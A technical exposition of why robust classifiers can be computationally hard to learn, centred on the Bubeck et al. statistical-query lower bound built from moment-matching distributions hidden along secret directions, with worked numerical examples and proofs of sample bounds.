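# Statistical-query lower bounds for learning robust classifiers on hidden-direction distributions

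## Adversarial examples and four explanations for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system err. The best-studied cases concern classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which learn their internal weights from labelled examples. These networks make few errors on ordinary photographs, but for most photographs there is a change too small for a person to see that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade without agreeing on its cause.

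Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

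Adversarial examples arise partly because many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a label's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value w. Moving every input by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.007 × w × n. In an image made of 150,000 numbers, that adds up 150,000 small increases. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

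Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other deployed models with techniques known for over a decade, and call visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, suggested that the obstacle might be computation. On their account, a classifier immune to small changes may exist, and a modest amount of data may be enough to identify it, but no feasible computation finds it. Their main evidence is a theorem about an artificial classification task. Stating the theorem requires exact definitions of "immune to small changes" and "classification task".

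### Robust loss, robust classifiers and tasks

Take an input to be a point x in d-dimensional space, that is, a list of d numbers, and let there be two labels, 0 and 1. A classifier f assigns a label to every point of the space. Fix a robustness radius r, the largest perturbation that the classifier must withstand. The robust loss of f on an input x with label y is then

ℓ_r(f, x, y) = 1 if f(x + z) ≠ y for some z with ‖z‖ ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

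The loss is 1 if the classifier gives even one point within distance r of x a label other than y. When r = 0, only x itself counts, so the robust loss becomes the ordinary error. Some researchers also require that the perturbed point truly belong to class y, but Bubeck and colleagues do not.

The length of the perturbation, written ‖z‖, can be measured by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. The panda perturbation changes each of 150,000 numbers by 0.007, so its maximum norm is 0.007 and its Euclidean norm is 0.007 × √150,000, or about 2.7. From here on, length means the Euclidean norm unless stated otherwise.

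A classifier is robust with radius r and error α if its average robust loss is at most α on each of the two classes separately. Both bounds are needed because a classifier that returns 0 for every input, however perturbed, is perfectly robust on class 0 but fails on all of class 1.

A one-dimensional example shows how much robust and ordinary accuracy can differ. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and class 1 evenly between 3 and 4. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at the point 2 is right on every input, and it stays right under perturbations up to length 1. A classifier that switches at 1.1 is also right on every input, so it scores the same on ordinary test data. At radius 1, however, every class 0 point above 0.1 can be moved past the switch, so the classifier's robust loss on class 0 averages 0.9.

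A classification task, in the sense that Bubeck and colleagues use, is a family of pairs of distributions (D₀, D₁). D₀ describes how inputs of class 0 arise, and D₁ does the same for class 1. The learner knows the family but not which member it faces. It receives n random inputs from each class and must return a classifier. The task is robustly learnable with n samples if some procedure returns a robust classifier with probability at least 2/3, whichever member of the family generated the data. (The 2/3 is arbitrary. About log(1/η) times as many samples bring the chance of failure down to η.)

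The definition uses a family of distribution pairs because, with only one pair, a learner could return the right classifier from memory and ignore the data. The problem becomes difficult when, for example, each member of the family separates the classes along a different direction in space, and the learner knows that some direction matters but not which. The definition sets no limit on running time, so even a procedure that examines every member of an enormous family counts as learning.

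Much of the theory uses one distribution, the standard Gaussian. In one dimension it is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, whose density is G(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π). In d dimensions it has d independent coordinates, each following that curve. Its density depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so the distribution looks the same from every direction, and its projection onto any line through the origin is the same bell curve. The squared length of a random point is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the typical length is near √d. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every point lies within a few units of distance 100 from the origin, even though the standard deviation along any single direction is only 1.

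### The four explanations

Bubeck and colleagues list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Finding it is feasible, and nobody has yet hit on the right algorithm.

At most one of the four explanations can hold for any one task, but the explanation may differ between tasks, such as classifying photographs and classifying audio recordings.

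*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) was the main work in 2018 on the non-existence of robust classifiers. It assumes that a smooth function turns a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions into an image, and that moving the vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If neither class takes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier, more than 80% of images lie within 2L of a point where the classifier's answer changes. The typical image, after rescaling, has length about √d, so when L is small and d is large, this distance is tiny relative to the image. Bubeck and colleagues reply that people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, which suggests that L for real images is too large for the bound to be informative. Fawzi and colleagues agree that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, smooth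 generators with many dimensions do not describe natural images, so the remaining disagreement is about images and human vision.

In a second result from that year, Gilmer and co-workers trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres and found adversarial examples almost everywhere. This does not support non-existence. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a classifier can solve the task robustly just by measuring the length of the input, so the trouble lies with the particular networks.

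Within months of making the list, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues identified a gap in it. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), they observe that a robust classifier might exist, and might even be known, but take far too long to evaluate on a given input. They would rephrase the first explanation to say that no *efficiently computable* robust classifier exists.

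For the data explanation, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave an example of two Gaussian classes for which robust learning takes roughly √d times as many samples as ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues consider this increase limited, because they can prove that a moderate number of samples suffices for a broad range of tasks that have robust classifiers. A later result further weakened the case for a general data shortage. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness increases the worst-case data requirement over all distributions by at most a constant factor, though the increase can still be larger for specific distributions.

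Research on defences bears on the last explanation, since every improved defence is a better algorithm. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported that the best published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, was 47%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. One defended network reaches 66.1% under attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255, and 88.7% on unaltered images, according to a March 2026 leaderboard snapshot reproduced in *Auto-ART* (2026). Some of the failure in 2018 therefore came from inferior methods. The remaining gap of more than 20 points could mean that better methods are still to be found, or that no method can close it completely.

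That leaves computation, which nobody had previously linked to adversarial examples, as far as Bubeck and colleagues knew. Goodfellow and colleagues had hinted at a link in 2014, when they noted that a large enough network can represent a robust function but that this doesn't guarantee training will find one. They hoped that more powerful optimisation methods might eventually help, which is an early form of the fourth explanation. If either the third or the fourth explanation were true, people would try many algorithms and get disappointing results, so more failed attempts cannot show which is right. The theorem proves that a whole class of algorithms must fail on some task, which at least shows that the third explanation is possible.

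### The theorem and its scales

The theorem first appeared in the May 2018 version. The June 2019 version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a fourth author, Yin Tat Lee. In that version of *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) added a second task, on which every efficient algorithm fails if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. They also added a note on a year of defence research and judged that the overall picture had hardly changed.

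The original theorem, which both versions contain, needs no unproved assumption but covers a narrower class of learners, those that may use only statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner requests the average of some bounded function over the data distribution and receives an answer that is accurate up to a small error. Informally, there is a classification task in d dimensions for which all of the following hold.

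- Almost all inputs have length at most a constant times √d.
- Every member of the family has a robust classifier whose radius is a large constant, and a number of samples proportional to d is enough to determine one.
- An ordinary, non-robust classifier is easy to learn in polynomial time, and a linear one will do.
- A learner restricted to statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to find a classifier that is robust even at a very small radius, and this remains true when the answers are exact to within an exponentially small error.

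Classifiers that are robust at a large perturbation radius exist, but finding one that is robust even at a tiny radius is hard. The lower bound would still apply if the learner aimed to withstand only perturbations a thousandth the size of those the best classifier withstands.

The designer of the task can set the large radius to any constant in advance, or let it grow with the dimension d at a rate just below the square root of log d, which the 2019 version states as (log d)^0.49. If the radius grows, the lower bound covers only queries with somewhat less exact answers. The growth is very slow. Ignoring constant factors, going from a thousand dimensions to a billion raises (log d)^0.49 from about 2.6 to 4.4, while √d, the typical length of an input, rises from 32 to more than 31,000. The guaranteed robustness therefore shrinks towards zero relative to the length of an input, but it is more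 substantial relative to the spread of the data. A Gaussian input has standard deviation 1 along any one direction, so a perturbation of length 3 can move a point from the middle of the bell curve far into its tail.

The theorem establishes that computation can be the obstacle to robust learning, but not that it is the obstacle for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues call proving a similar result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. They add that the question is hard even to state, because nobody agrees on what the natural distribution of images is.

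The task also depends on moments. The j-th moment of a distribution on the line is the average of t^j. For the standard Gaussian, the first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. A coin toss that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance has moments 0, 1, 0 and 1, so it matches the Gaussian up to the third moment and differs at the fourth. Someone who knew only the averages of t, t² and t³ could not tell the two distributions apart, although the coin takes only two values and the Gaussian takes every value on the line. Bubeck and colleagues construct two classes that each match the Gaussian, along a small number of secret directions, in a number of moments that grows as a small power of d. In every remaining direction of the original d-dimensional space, both classes are exactly Gaussian.

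## The hidden-direction distributions and their robust classifier

The construction behind the theorem starts with two distributions on a line, A for class 0 and B for class 1. In a small example, A is the coin toss from above, with the values −1 and +1. B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and +√3, about ±1.73, with probability 1/6 each.

### A worked case with five points

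Like the coin toss, B matches the Gaussian's first three moments. B's odd moments are 0 because it is symmetric around 0, and its second moment is 2 × 1/6 × 3 = 1. The classes differ in their fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 2 × 1/6 × 9 = 3 for B, the Gaussian value. B also matches the Gaussian's fifth moment but not its sixth, which is 9 for B and 15 for the Gaussian. Although their first three moments agree, the two classes never take the same value, and their closest points, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart.

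We can smooth the distributions by multiplying every point by √0.99 and adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The scaling keeps the variance at 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. The moments that matched those of a standard Gaussian still match, because the j-th moment of the sum depends only on the first j moments of the original points, and the same two steps leave a standard Gaussian unchanged. A now consists of two narrow bell curves centred at ±0.995, and B of three, centred at 0 and ±1.723. The standard deviation of the noise, here 0.1, is called the thickness of the distribution.

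A natural classifier returns the class of the nearest of the five centres. Its output changes at ±0.497 and ±1.359, the midpoints between neighbouring centres. An input of class A that started at +0.995 is mislabelled if the noise moves it more than 0.364 outward (3.64 standard deviations) or more than 0.497 inward (almost five standard deviations). The outward shift has a probability of about 0.0135%, and the inward shift is far less likely.

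Now allow a perturbation of length 0.2. The noise needs to cover only the remaining 0.164 outward or 0.297 inward, and these events have probabilities of 5.0% and 0.15%. In class B, the outer centres border on class A only on their inner side, and the middle centre is 0.497 from the nearest switch, so B suffers less. The average robust loss comes to:

| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.014% | 5.2% |
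| Class B | 0.005% | 1.9% |

The classifier fails on more than half of class A at radius 0.364, which is half the distance between the closest centres. Thinner bell curves would lower the error at smaller radii, but no thickness would raise the robust radius above half the gap between the classes.

### Matching more moments

Matching three moments is not enough to make the hidden direction hard to find. To match more, Bubeck and colleagues use Gauss-Hermite quadrature, a classical method for computing integrals that replaces the bell curve with a few carefully chosen points and probabilities.

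The points come from the Hermite polynomials. These start with He₀(t) = 1 and He₁(t) = t, and continue by the rule

He_{n+1}(t) = t · He_n(t) − n · He_{n−1}(t).

The next two are He₂(t) = t² − 1, with roots ±1, and He₃(t) = t³ − 3t, with roots 0 and ±√3. The worked case uses these roots. In general, the n-point distribution is supported on the n roots of He_n and assigns each root x probability n!/(n · He_{n−1}(x))². For n = 3, this gives 2/3 at 0 and 1/6 at each of ±√3, as above.

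The n-point distribution matches the first 2n − 1 moments of the Gaussian. Dividing any polynomial p of degree at most 2n − 1 by He_n gives p = q · He_n + s, with q and s of degree below n. The term q · He_n averages to 0 under the Gaussian, because the product of He_n with any polynomial of degree below n does. It also averages to 0 under the n-point distribution, because He_n vanishes at every one of the points. So p has the same average as s under each distribution. The probabilities are exactly those that make the two distributions give the same average for every polynomial of degree below n, including s, so they also give the same average for p.

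In the 2018 construction, A uses the m roots of He_m and B the m + 1 roots of He_{m+1}. A matches 2m − 1 moments and B matches 2m + 1, so both match at least m, which is all that the proof needs. Consecutive Hermite polynomials have no root in common, and their roots keep a respectable distance:

| Points in A and B | Moments that both match | Smallest distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
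| 4 and 5 | 7 | 0.52 |
| 10 and 11 | 19 | 0.33 |

These distances are already close to 1/√m, which is 0.71, 0.50 and 0.32 for the three rows. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the distance never falls below a constant times 1/√m. The derivative of He_{m+1} is a multiple of He_m, so the points of A are the peaks and troughs of the polynomial whose roots are the points of B. For example, the curve t³ − 3t turns at ±1. After multiplication by e^(−t²/4), the polynomial satisfies the equation of a mass on a spring whose stiffness is at most about m. Such a mass takes a quarter of a period to move from the centre to its furthest point, which is at least about π/(2√m) at that stiffness. This bounds the distance from a root outward to the next peak. A similar comparison, with a term like friction, bounds the distance from the peak to the following root.

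Bubeck and colleagues set the thickness to 1/m. Half the gap between the classes is about 1/(2√m), or √m/2 standard deviations of the noise. At m = 10 this is 1.6 standard deviations, and the classes overlap noticeably. At m = 100 it is five, and the noise moves a point past the midpoint between the classes less than once in a million draws. The probability of crossing falls exponentially in m.

A thickness of zero would separate the classes perfectly, but it would break the lower bound. The proof requires the ratio of each class's density to the Gaussian density, along with the ratio's derivatives, to stay below certain powers of m, and a distribution on isolated points has no density. The problem is not limited to this proof technique, since Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) showed in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* that lattice algorithms find the hidden direction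 quickly for extremely thin distributions.

### Hiding the line in d dimensions

On a line, anyone can plot the data and see the separate clusters. The next step is to conceal which line carries them. Choose a unit vector v in d-dimensional space, the hidden direction. To produce an input of class A, draw a standard Gaussian vector, remove its component along v, and put in its place a number t drawn from A. Class B works in the same way with t drawn from B. The density of class A at a point x is then

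P(x) = A(v·x) · e^(−‖x − (v·x)v‖²/2) / (2π)^((d−1)/2),

where v·x is the coordinate of x along v. The first factor is the one-dimensional density and the rest is an ordinary Gaussian in the d − 1 perpendicular directions.

Geometrically, each bell curve on the line becomes a flat slab. In the worked case, a slab has standard deviation 0.1 across its thickness and 1 in every other direction. Class A consists of two parallel slabs, and class B consists of three, interleaved with them. Both classes have their mean at the origin, and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Comparing the class means or looking for directions of unusually high or low variance therefore doesn't reveal the hidden direction.

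Looking along a random direction does not help either. Let u be a unit vector and c = u·v the cosine of its angle with the hidden direction. The coordinate of an input along u is c·t plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − c². If M₄ is the fourth moment of t, the fourth moment along u is 3 + c⁴(M₄ − 3). For class A in the worked case, M₄ is 1.04 after the noise is added, which gives 3 − 1.96c⁴. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has a cosine of around 1/√d = 0.01, so the fourth moment along it is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ below the Gaussian's 3.

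A learner needs to know v almost exactly. Even at c = 0.9, where the guess is 26 degrees from v, the perpendicular directions contribute noise of standard deviation 0.44, while half the gap between the nearest centres shrinks to 0.33, so the clusters overlap.

### What one direction can and cannot do

A learner can still find v in the worked case by comparing all directions at once. For each direction u, consider the average of ‖x‖²(u·x)², which is the variance along u with long inputs weighted more heavily. For a standard Gaussian, this average is d + 2 in every direction. For class A, it is also d + 2 in every direction perpendicular to v, but along v it is d + 2 + (M₄ − 3), or d + 0.04. In 1,000 dimensions, the learner must therefore find the one direction where the average is 1,000.04 instead of 1,002. Polynomially many samples are enough to detect this 0.2% difference, and a standard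 eigenvector computation on a d × d matrix then returns v. This works even though B matches more moments than A, because both classes share the same v.

If the first m moments match and the next one does not, the learner can similarly estimate the averages of all products of m + 1 coordinates. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this recovers v approximately with about d^(m+1) samples and a similar amount of time, which is polynomial in d for any fixed m. A bound that is exponential in a power of d therefore requires m to grow with d, and with one hidden direction the gap of order 1/√m then shrinks toward zero.

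No other pair of distributions can match as many moments and be further apart by more than a constant factor. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, a paper on learning from partly wrong labels, point to the underlying reason. Consider a step function that is 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left. One polynomial lies just above this step everywhere, and another lies just below it. Any distribution that matches enough moments gives both polynomials the same averages as the Gaussian does, so its probability of landing to the right of the threshold must lie between two nearly equal numbers. Determining that probability to within c requires polynomials of degree of order 1/c², a figure that Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*,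 state for halfspaces, the many-dimensional version of such a threshold. With m matched moments, the probability of every half-line is therefore within a constant times 1/√m of its Gaussian value.

This limits how wide the gap between A and B can be. Near the centre, an interval of length L has Gaussian probability of about 0.4L. The interval is the difference of two half-lines, so its probability under both A and B must also be about 0.4L, up to an error of order 1/√m. Once L exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of 1/√m, both classes have some probability inside the interval, so it cannot belong to one class alone or lie empty between them.

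Even a small radius limits the designer of a hard task to few matched moments. A radius of 0.2 needs a gap above 0.4, which allows about six points in A and hence 11 matched moments. Finding the direction by twelfth moments takes on the order of d¹² operations. That is 10³⁶ operations in 1,000 dimensions, which is infeasible in practice, but the count grows only polynomially in d. A radius of 0.2 is also far below the large constant in the theorem.

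### Many directions and a vote

Bubeck and colleagues escape by planting the same one-dimensional distribution along k directions instead of one. They choose k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, whose span is the hidden subspace. An input of class A has k independent draws from A as its coordinates along these vectors, an input of class B has k independent draws from B, and in the remaining d − k directions both are standard Gaussian. The density for class A is the product

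A(u₁·x) · … · A(u_k·x) · G(u_{k+1}·x) · … · G(u_d·x),

where the vectors from u_{k+1} onward complete the set to a full system of coordinates and G is the bell curve. For class B, the density B replaces A.

The independence of the hidden coordinates matters because if they were all copies of one draw, u₁·x and u₂·x would always be equal, and their correlation would be visible in the second moments. With independent draws, the average of a product such as (u₁·x)²(u₂·x)⁴ is the product of the separate averages, and each of those equals its Gaussian value as long as the exponent is at most m. Every polynomial in the d coordinates of total degree at most m therefore has the same average over class A, class B and the standard Gaussian, just as it would with a single hidden direction.

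Two points that differ by at least g in each of k perpendicular directions are at least g√k apart, by Pythagoras. With g of order 1/√m, this separation is of order √(k/m), which can be large even though the gap in each direction is tiny.

Some of the k coordinates will not be close to their centres, so the classifier must tolerate exceptions. If the worked case, with thickness 0.1, is planted along 100 directions, each hidden coordinate has a 95.4% chance of lying within 0.2 of the centre it was drawn around. Only about one input in 100 has all its hidden coordinates that close, but over 99% of inputs have at least 90. An input is A-typical if at least 90 of its 100 hidden coordinates lie within 0.2 of a centre of A, and B-typical if the same holds for centres of B.

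An A-typical point and a B-typical point each have at most ten exceptions, so in at least 80 coordinates the first lies near a centre of A and the second near a centre of B. They differ by at least 0.728 − 0.4 = 0.328 in each of those coordinates, so they are at least 0.328 × √80, or about 2.9, apart. The robust classifier returns A if the input is closer to the set of A-typical points than to the set of B-typical points, and B otherwise. A perturbation must cover at least half the distance between the sets to change the answer for a typical input, so the classifier has a robustness radius of almost 1.5 with an error below 1%. With a single direction, the same intervals guarantee a radius of only 0.16, and 4.6% of inputs fall outside them.

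The classifier combines evidence from many coordinates, so an attacker has to change a large number of them to change its output. The general proof uses the same 90% rule. When the thickness is 1/m, each coordinate strays with probability exponentially small in m, and an input is atypical only if a tenth of the k independent coordinates stray. The error is therefore exponentially small in km.

Adding directions alone does not make the task hard. In the worked case with 100 directions, the length-weighted variance is d + 0.04 throughout the hidden subspace and d + 2 outside it, so the earlier computation still reveals the subspace. The number of matched moments, m, must also grow so that moment computations fail, while the number of directions, k, must grow to keep the radius from shrinking. The proof of the statistical-query lower bound requires k to stay below a small constant times m ·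 log d / log m.

That condition determines how large the radius can be. Let m = d^γ for a small constant γ. Then log m = γ · log d, so k/m can reach a constant times 1/γ, and the radius √(k/m) can reach a constant times √(1/γ). Doubling the radius requires dividing γ by four, which reduces the number of matched moments to its fourth root. The dimension must also be very large. Ignoring constants, γ = 1/10 gives m = 10 only when d is ten billion.

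The radius of (log d)^0.49 in the 2019 version by Bubeck and colleagues comes from the same formula. Here γ can shrink as d grows, provided that m still increases. If log m grows like (log d)^0.02, then log d / log m is (log d)^0.98, and its square root is (log d)^0.49. The exponent can come as close to 1/2 as desired. Fewer moments then match, so the lower bound covers only less exact answers.

Anyone who knows the hidden vectors can run the robust classifier cheaply. It takes k inner products, each with d multiplications, to get the hidden coordinates. For each coordinate, the program computes the distance to the nearest interval of A. It then squares these distances and adds up the smallest 90%, which gives the squared distance to the A-typical set, and does the same for B. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the inner products take a million multiplications, a trivial amount for a computer.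 The difficulty of the task lies entirely in finding the subspace. (The learner knows a huge family of nearly perpendicular candidates, each with its vectors already fixed, but not which one produced the data.)

### Pancakes, and tasks that hide only the rule

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced the idea of hiding a moment-matching distribution in one direction in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2016; conference version 2017). Their main example is a mixture of Gaussians they describe as "parallel pancakes". This is one of the stacks of slabs above, with centres from Gauss-Hermite quadrature and thin Gaussian noise around them. The learner receives unlabelled inputs from the whole stack and has to describe the mixture. The components hardly overlap, and a number of samples proportional to k · log d is enough, where k is now the number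 of pancakes. But a learner limited to statistical queries needs time that grows like d to a power proportional to k.

This setting has no labels, no perturbations and only one hidden direction. "Robust" in the title refers to estimates that tolerate some corrupted data, not to withstanding small changes to an input. Bubeck and colleagues added a second stack that fits between the slabs of the first, so that the two could serve as classes, and then went from one direction to many. Using many directions required a new proof, because the 2016 argument relies heavily on there being only one. The new proof is less precise, but it allows the large k needed to keep the classes from lying close together.

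The one-dimensional distribution can be chosen freely, and later authors have adapted it to other problems. Diakonikolas and Kane, in the paper on wrong labels, kept a single direction with one distribution per label, but built those distributions from evenly spaced points instead of Hermite roots. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) starts from a Gaussian whose mean is slightly off zero and lets an adversary delete some of the samples. With suitable deletions, the remaining samples match many moments of a Gaussian with mean zero, so missing data alone can produce a distribution of the required kind.

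Multi-index models are easy to confuse with this family of problems because they also involve a hidden subspace. In a multi-index model, the label depends only on the input's projection onto an unknown low-dimensional subspace, but the inputs may be fully Gaussian. The simplest case is a single halfspace, where the label is 1 on one side of a hidden plane and 0 on the other. When the inputs are fully Gaussian, unlabelled inputs contain no information about the subspace. In the 2018 construction, unlabelled inputs do contain such information, because each class is non-Gaussian along the hidden directions.

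A robust classifier can exist in the 2018 task of Bubeck and colleagues only because the inputs leave a gap between the two classes. If the inputs were fully Gaussian and the hidden plane passed through the origin, 16% of them would lie within 0.2 of the plane and 68% within 1. Any other rule that gives each label half of the inputs would leave at least as many near its boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi and colleagues used to argue that robust classifiers may not exist. At the radius of almost 1.5 that the vote over 100 directions achieved, any such rule would leave at least about 86% of inputs open to attack.

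Multi-index models can also be hard to learn, but because of noise in the labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) consider data in which some labels contradict every rule in the class under study. They prove that, even with exactly Gaussian inputs, coming within a factor 1 + c of the best achievable error requires either exponentially many statistical queries or a very small tolerance, which for halfspaces is d to a negative power of order 1/c². In the 2018 task, by contrast, there is a rule that makes almost no errors and keeps its accuracy under perturbation.

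## Why a few samples suffice when time is unlimited

A modest amount of data is enough to identify the hidden subspace. Bubeck and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about tasks whose robust classifiers all come from a finite list F. For each pair of distributions in the family, F must contain at least one classifier that is robust with radius r and error α.

The learner in the theorem uses robust empirical risk minimisation. It draws n samples from each class and goes through the list. For each classifier, it finds the fraction of samples in each class that some perturbation of length at most r would make the classifier get wrong. The larger of the two fractions is the classifier's score, and the learner returns the classifier with the lowest score. (Adversarial training is a practical approximation of this procedure for neural networks.)

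Let α' be the extra error that the learner may add to α, and |F| the number of classifiers in the list. If n is at least a constant times

(α + α')/α'² × log|F|,

then with probability at least 2/3 the learner returns a classifier that is robust with radius r and error α + α'.

### The proof

Suppose first that α = 0, so the list contains a perfect classifier, which always scores 0. The learner can fail only if a bad classifier, one whose robust loss exceeds α' on one of the classes, also scores 0. Each sample from that class raises the bad classifier's score above 0 with probability above α'. The score therefore remains 0 after n such samples with probability below (1 − α')ⁿ, which is at most e^(−α'n).

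There are at most |F| bad classifiers. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them survives is at most the sum of their individual survival probabilities, which is at most |F| × e^(−α'n). This falls below 1/3 once n exceeds (log|F| + 1.1)/α'. The list of candidates can be long because this threshold depends on its length only through log|F|, which merely doubles when the number of candidates is squared.

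If α is above 0, even the best classifier fails on some samples, and the learner has to distinguish its score from that of a slightly worse classifier. By the Chernoff bound, the score of a classifier with true robust loss p is off by more than t with probability at most about e^(−nt²/3p), for t up to p. By the union bound, all the scores are then probably accurate to within a constant times √(p × log|F|/n).

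With n as in the theorem, this error is below α'/2 when p is near α + α'. The good classifier then scores at most α + α'/2, and any classifier with a loss above α + α' scores more than that, so the learner does not choose it. The learner also avoids much worse classifiers, because the error in the score grows only like √p while the loss grows like p.

A nonzero α can considerably increase the number of samples needed. For α' = 0.01, the factor in front of log|F| rises from 100 at α = 0 to 1,100 at α = 0.1. The radius does not appear in the formula because the proof depends only on how often some allowed perturbation causes an error, and for a fixed classifier and sample, either one does or none does.

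### Samples and candidates for the hidden subspace

For the hidden-subspace task, F contains one voting classifier for each candidate subspace. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Bubeck and colleagues use the standard bound on the number of nearly perpendicular directions to conclude that log|F| is at most of order d.

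If log|F| = d = 1,000 and α' = 0.01, and we treat the tiny error of the right voting classifier as zero, the learner needs about 100,000 samples from each class. But the list has e^1000, or about 10^434, entries. A computer testing 10^18 candidates per second would need about 10^416 seconds to test them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

This is the largest list that the bound on log|F| allows. Bubeck and colleagues construct a smaller family for their lower bound, with 2^(d^c) members for some small constant c. Its size still grows faster than any polynomial in d, but at d = 1,000 it may be far below 10^434.

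The task needs even fewer samples than the theorem suggests, because wrong candidates are easy to rule out. A wrong subspace is nearly perpendicular to the right one, and along it both classes look almost exactly Gaussian. A voting classifier built on it returns 0 about equally often for the two classes, so it misclassifies about half or more of the samples from at least one class. Each sample from that class rules it out with probability about 1/2, so about 1,500 samples per class are enough to eliminate all e^1000 wrong candidates.

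### Infinite families and image generators

Many families are infinite, for example when the hidden vectors can be any set of k vectors instead of one from a fixed list. Bubeck and colleagues handle this with a cover, a finite set of representative distribution pairs such that every pair in the family is close to one of them. The learner tests only the representatives' robust classifiers. The number of representatives is called the covering number, and its logarithm replaces log|F|. A set of k vectors in d dimensions consists of kd numbers, so rounding each number to a fine grid gives a cover whose size has a logarithm of order kd, up to a logarithmic factor.

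A robust classifier tolerates two kinds of change in the data, so distributions can be "close" in two senses. If a fraction α' of the inputs moves arbitrarily far, the robust loss rises by at most α'. If every input moves by at most r', a classifier robust at radius r is still robust at radius r − r' with the same error. The second kind of change matters for data on a thin surface, because shifting the surface slightly can leave the old and new distributions with almost no points in common. Bubeck and colleagues allow both changes together, and the learner obtains a classifier with radius r − r' and error α + 2α'.

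Their main application is to generators, neural networks that turn a random Gaussian vector into an input such as an image. They assume that each class lies within distance r' of the output of some generator with a given architecture, at most d units per layer, and weights between −B and B. Rounding the weights to a grid gives a cover. A rounding error can grow by a factor of about dB in each layer, so the grid spacing must shrink exponentially with the number of layers. The number of grid points becomes enormous, but its logarithm is only of order

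(number of weights) × (number of layers) × log(dB/δ),

where δ is the further loss of radius and accuracy that the rounding causes.

For a generator with a million weights, ten layers, d = 1,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm of the covering number is about 10^8. With α = 0 and α' = 0.01, the learner needs about 10^10 samples per class, ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class. The theorem rules out a need for exponentially many samples, but it doesn't show that existing data sets are large enough.

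The generator assumption is also demanding. Nobody has to know the generator, but it must exist, and r' must be smaller than r for any robustness to remain. The panda perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 2.7 over 150,000 numbers. To guarantee any robustness at that radius, the generator would have to reproduce each photograph with a typical error below 0.007 per number, the typical size of the perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues regard closeness to a generator as a standard assumption and do not test it on images. They also assume throughout that every pair of distributions in the family has a robust classifier.

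### Whether robustness costs extra data

In an example by Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning takes about √d times as many samples as ordinary learning, which may seem to contradict the theorem. The two classes are Gaussians centred at θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are typically of size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4).

One labelled sample is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses the sample's coordinates as weights, flipping their signs if the sample came from the second class, and labels a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. The signal in this sum is d, and the noise is about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

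Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, so pushing each coordinate against its weight changes the sum by about εσd. This exceeds the signal once σ is larger than 1/ε. Averaging n samples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n, so the attack fails once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learner needs at least this many samples, up to a factor of log d.

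Bubeck and colleagues observe that the example is essentially a family of 2^d distributions, so their theorem provides a robust classifier from order d samples. The two results agree, since √d is below that. The example is also hard in a different way from the hidden-subspace task. The learner needs more data but hardly any computation, since it only has to take an average.

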